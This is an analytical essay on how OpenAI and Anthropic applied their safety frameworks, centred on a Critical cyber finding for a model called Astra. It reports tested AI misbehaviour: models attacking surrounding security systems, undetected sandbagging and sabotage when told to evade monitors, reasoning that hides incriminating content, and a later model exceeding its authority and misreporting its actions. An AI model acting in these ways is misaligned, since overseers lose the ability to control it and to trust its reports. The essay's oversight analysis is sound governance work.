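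That pause is therefore poor evidence that the threshold worked. The narrower restrictions that OpenAI imposed on 7 August are better evidence, because they applied to Astra specifically and OpenAI gave the possible Critical finding as its reason. Nobody outside the company can work out how many weeks of delay the threshold caused. A spokesperson told Fortune only that everything had paused after Hugging Face and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe.

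### Strict and loose readings of the halt

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. People could disagree about when this duty begins, which work it covers and what ends it.

| Point in dispute | Strict reading | Loose reading | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duty begins | 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical | 1 September, when it confirmed Critical | Restricted work on Astra from 7 August |
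| What must stop | All further development of Astra | Work without adequate safeguards | Let some training and evaluation continue |
| What ends the halt | A complete written standard for Critical | A description of the safeguards required | Described its new controls in a series of posts |

OpenAI's conduct does not satisfy the strict reading, because Astra's development never fully stopped after 7 August. It does satisfy the loose reading, but on that reading the confirmation on 1 September did not stop any work, since the largest run had restarted four days earlier.

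The text gives some support to each side. OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, which suggests that it should act before it is certain. But if it had a complete standard ready on 7 August, it had no duty to halt. On 18 August it wrote that it had defined stronger requirements over the weeks since the incident and started to implement them, but it did not say when they were complete. Some of the Astra training that continued in early August may therefore have taken place before the standard it was supposed to meet was complete.

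The framework's appendix describes controls only for High, and OpenAI had not finished the update it expected to make before any model reached Critical. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the 2025 version, saying that it "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. The criticism was fair in this case because, although OpenAI acted seriously and at considerable sacrifice, the framework left the company free to decide what action to take.

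Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign. She argued that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, without deciding beforehand how long the delay will be, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom thought that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Anthropic, which in February had dropped its promise to pause, had said days earlier that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its August Risk Report.

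### Whether Astra's safeguards were good enough

OpenAI also had to judge that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. On its set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten attempts on Astra would succeed at least once with probability

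1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59 per cent

Six attempts on Astra would give about the same chance, 41 per cent, as one attempt on Sol. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers to block dangerous output and monitoring to detect abuse across several conversations. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

To test for misalignment, OpenAI recreated the incentive behind the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checked whether they would try to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol did so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI did not report the number of tests alongside these results. If Astra had 50, its true rate could still plausibly be almost 6 per cent. In its system card, OpenAI also accepts that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment results show.

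OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

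These findings weaken one of the main safeguards OpenAI relied on to continue development. They also matter for later thresholds, because a model that can underperform undetected could appear to be below a threshold it has crossed. OpenAI disclosed the problem on the day it released Astra and argued that better alignment made up for it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That supports the argument, provided that the monitors that raised the flags did not miss more of Astra's misconduct than of Sol's.

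### GPT-6.1 Astra

Within a month, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had expected to use it in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, Kanchwala writes in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope of its authority and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

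This shows that OpenAI will give up a planned product for safety reasons even when no capability threshold requires it. The Preparedness Framework sets no limit on how often a model may exceed its authority or misreport its actions. It does allow OpenAI to cite good alignment as a reason to believe that a model with dangerous capabilities is safe, and evidence of deception would undermine that argument. So the decision was consistent with the framework, but it depended on a company standard that outsiders could not have applied.

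If each new model must do at least as well as the last one, the standard rises with every improvement, but if OpenAI uses a fixed pass mark, a later model could be less honest than its predecessor and still pass. A statement that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on two tests doesn't show which rule OpenAI used. The decision also covered only one model in the series, since OpenAI published a safety document for another, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

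### The promised rewrite

OpenAI promised in August to develop the Preparedness Framework so that it covered training and deployment together and better reflected the abilities of future models. It also said it intended to involve outside organisations. In late September, when it published its guidelines on safety cases, it said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework. Its *Safety* news page lists nine items from 7 October to 9 November, including a new tool for stopping AI workloads, but not the new framework. OpenAI's latest overall account of its safeguards is *Managing frontier AI risk*, an 18 November post that covers research, internal deployment and external deployment.

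The post shows how far practice has moved ahead of the framework. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research workloads, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much faster than the half-hour steps it described in August, but the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice the problem and give the order.

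Some of these practices work like thresholds. In August, for instance, OpenAI began to require its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. The trigger is a comparison with a named model, so staff can apply it without first deciding whether a danger is severe. This is a useful addition, but outsiders have to piece such rules together from several posts. The Safety Advisory Group reviews each change to the framework and company leaders approve it, but a practice described in a blog post could lapse without that process.

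### Anthropic's change to ASL-3

In May 2025, eight days before first applying its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. After the change, it could meet the standard without showing that it could protect its model weights from such insiders.

There is a reasonable case for the change. The novices Claude Opus 4 might have helped make weapons were more likely to try a jailbreak than to recruit a skilled employee who could steal the weights. Protection against trusted staff is expensive and can slow research, so a company may sensibly put its effort elsewhere. Anthropic published the narrower wording before it applied the standard, which is more honest than claiming to meet a requirement it had not met.

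Against this, the possibility of theft by insiders was not new in May 2025. Anthropic had accepted the broader requirement when it was further from having to meet it. Criminals can also bribe or threaten staff, so excluding insiders may weaken the protection against the criminal gangs that remained on the list. Even small individual risks add up. If 200 employees could reach the weights and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of helping a thief in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be

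1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18 per cent

These numbers are invented, but they show why the size of the excluded group matters. RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as criminals.

Anthropic complied with its policy as amended. Whether it would have complied with the earlier version depends on its internal security, which outsiders could not observe. The timing of the amendment is troubling. A company might amend a requirement shortly before the deadline because it discovered during final preparations that the requirement was badly written, or because it discovered that it couldn't meet a good one, and outsiders can't tell which.

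### OpenAI's first High model for cyber

In February 2026, OpenAI first deployed a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Two months earlier, Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though new models could reach High and was setting up a Frontier Risk Council with experienced cyber defenders.

The framework's wording supports two readings of what OpenAI then had to do. The column listing safeguards for a High cyber model requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and it contains no exception. On a strict reading, OpenAI had to show such protection for any High cyber model that its staff used widely.

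The neighbouring column, which explains the danger, supports a narrower duty. It describes models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A defender of OpenAI could argue that a model without this ability does not pose the danger and so does not need the safeguards. The section on autonomy can be read the same way, because it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model also has High or Critical capability in another area.

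The two readings differ less in practice than they first seem to, and mainly over who has the burden of proof. The framework lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments that can show a model is safe from misalignment. On the strict reading, OpenAI could therefore have met its duty by testing the model, finding that it could not act alone for long, and documenting this in a safeguards report. On the narrower reading, it could assume that the duty didn't apply until it had evidence of autonomy.

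I think the wording better supports the strict reading, because the safeguards column is where the framework sets out what OpenAI must do.

The ambiguity still mattered because California had just made it illegal for large developers to break their own published frameworks. OpenAI had two months' warning that a High model was likely, so it had time to clarify the ambiguous sentence.

### What helps and hinders outside checking

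OpenAI's public announcements made the Astra case possible to examine. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish results for major deployments, and Astra was still unreleased on 7 August, so the early disclosure went beyond that promise. Without the dates in the announcements, nobody could have seen that the largest run restarted before the Critical finding, or that Astra was released two days after it. Google also announced that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached Google's own thresholds, which allows the same kind of comparison.

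OpenAI gave less detail about the work. A "significant number" of paused workloads could mean a tenth of them or nearly all. A list showing each type of work, the date it stopped, the condition for resuming and the person who approved the restart would have settled most of the argument over the halt. OpenAI could have grouped similar projects to protect commercial secrets.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives outsiders only a weak check on whether the company follows its thresholds. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members for one-year terms, choose the chair and can make decisions without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees, but not the public, may ask for a summary of the group's recommendations on capability levels. In its announcements about Astra on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI did not mention what the group had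 recommended.

A dispute about staffing makes it harder to tell who is responsible. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. Constantin (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*, and they largely agree that senior staff in different teams are now responsible for different dangers. OpenAI says that its leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all report to Jain. This arrangement could bring expertise closer to the research or leave nobody below Jain with an overview of all the risks.

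Outside testers could have given a more independent judgement. On 7 August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. When it confirmed the Critical finding, it attributed the conclusion to its own investigation and did not report whether any outside body agreed. Under its framework, OpenAI decides whether to seek outside evaluation of capabilities or outside stress-testing of safeguards.

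Companies also need some freedom to amend their policies, because they will discover mistakes. That freedom would be harder to abuse if a weaker requirement could apply only to models whose training began after the company published the change. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to meet its earlier security standard for Claude Opus 4 or openly declare an exception, but it could still have used the narrower standard for later models.
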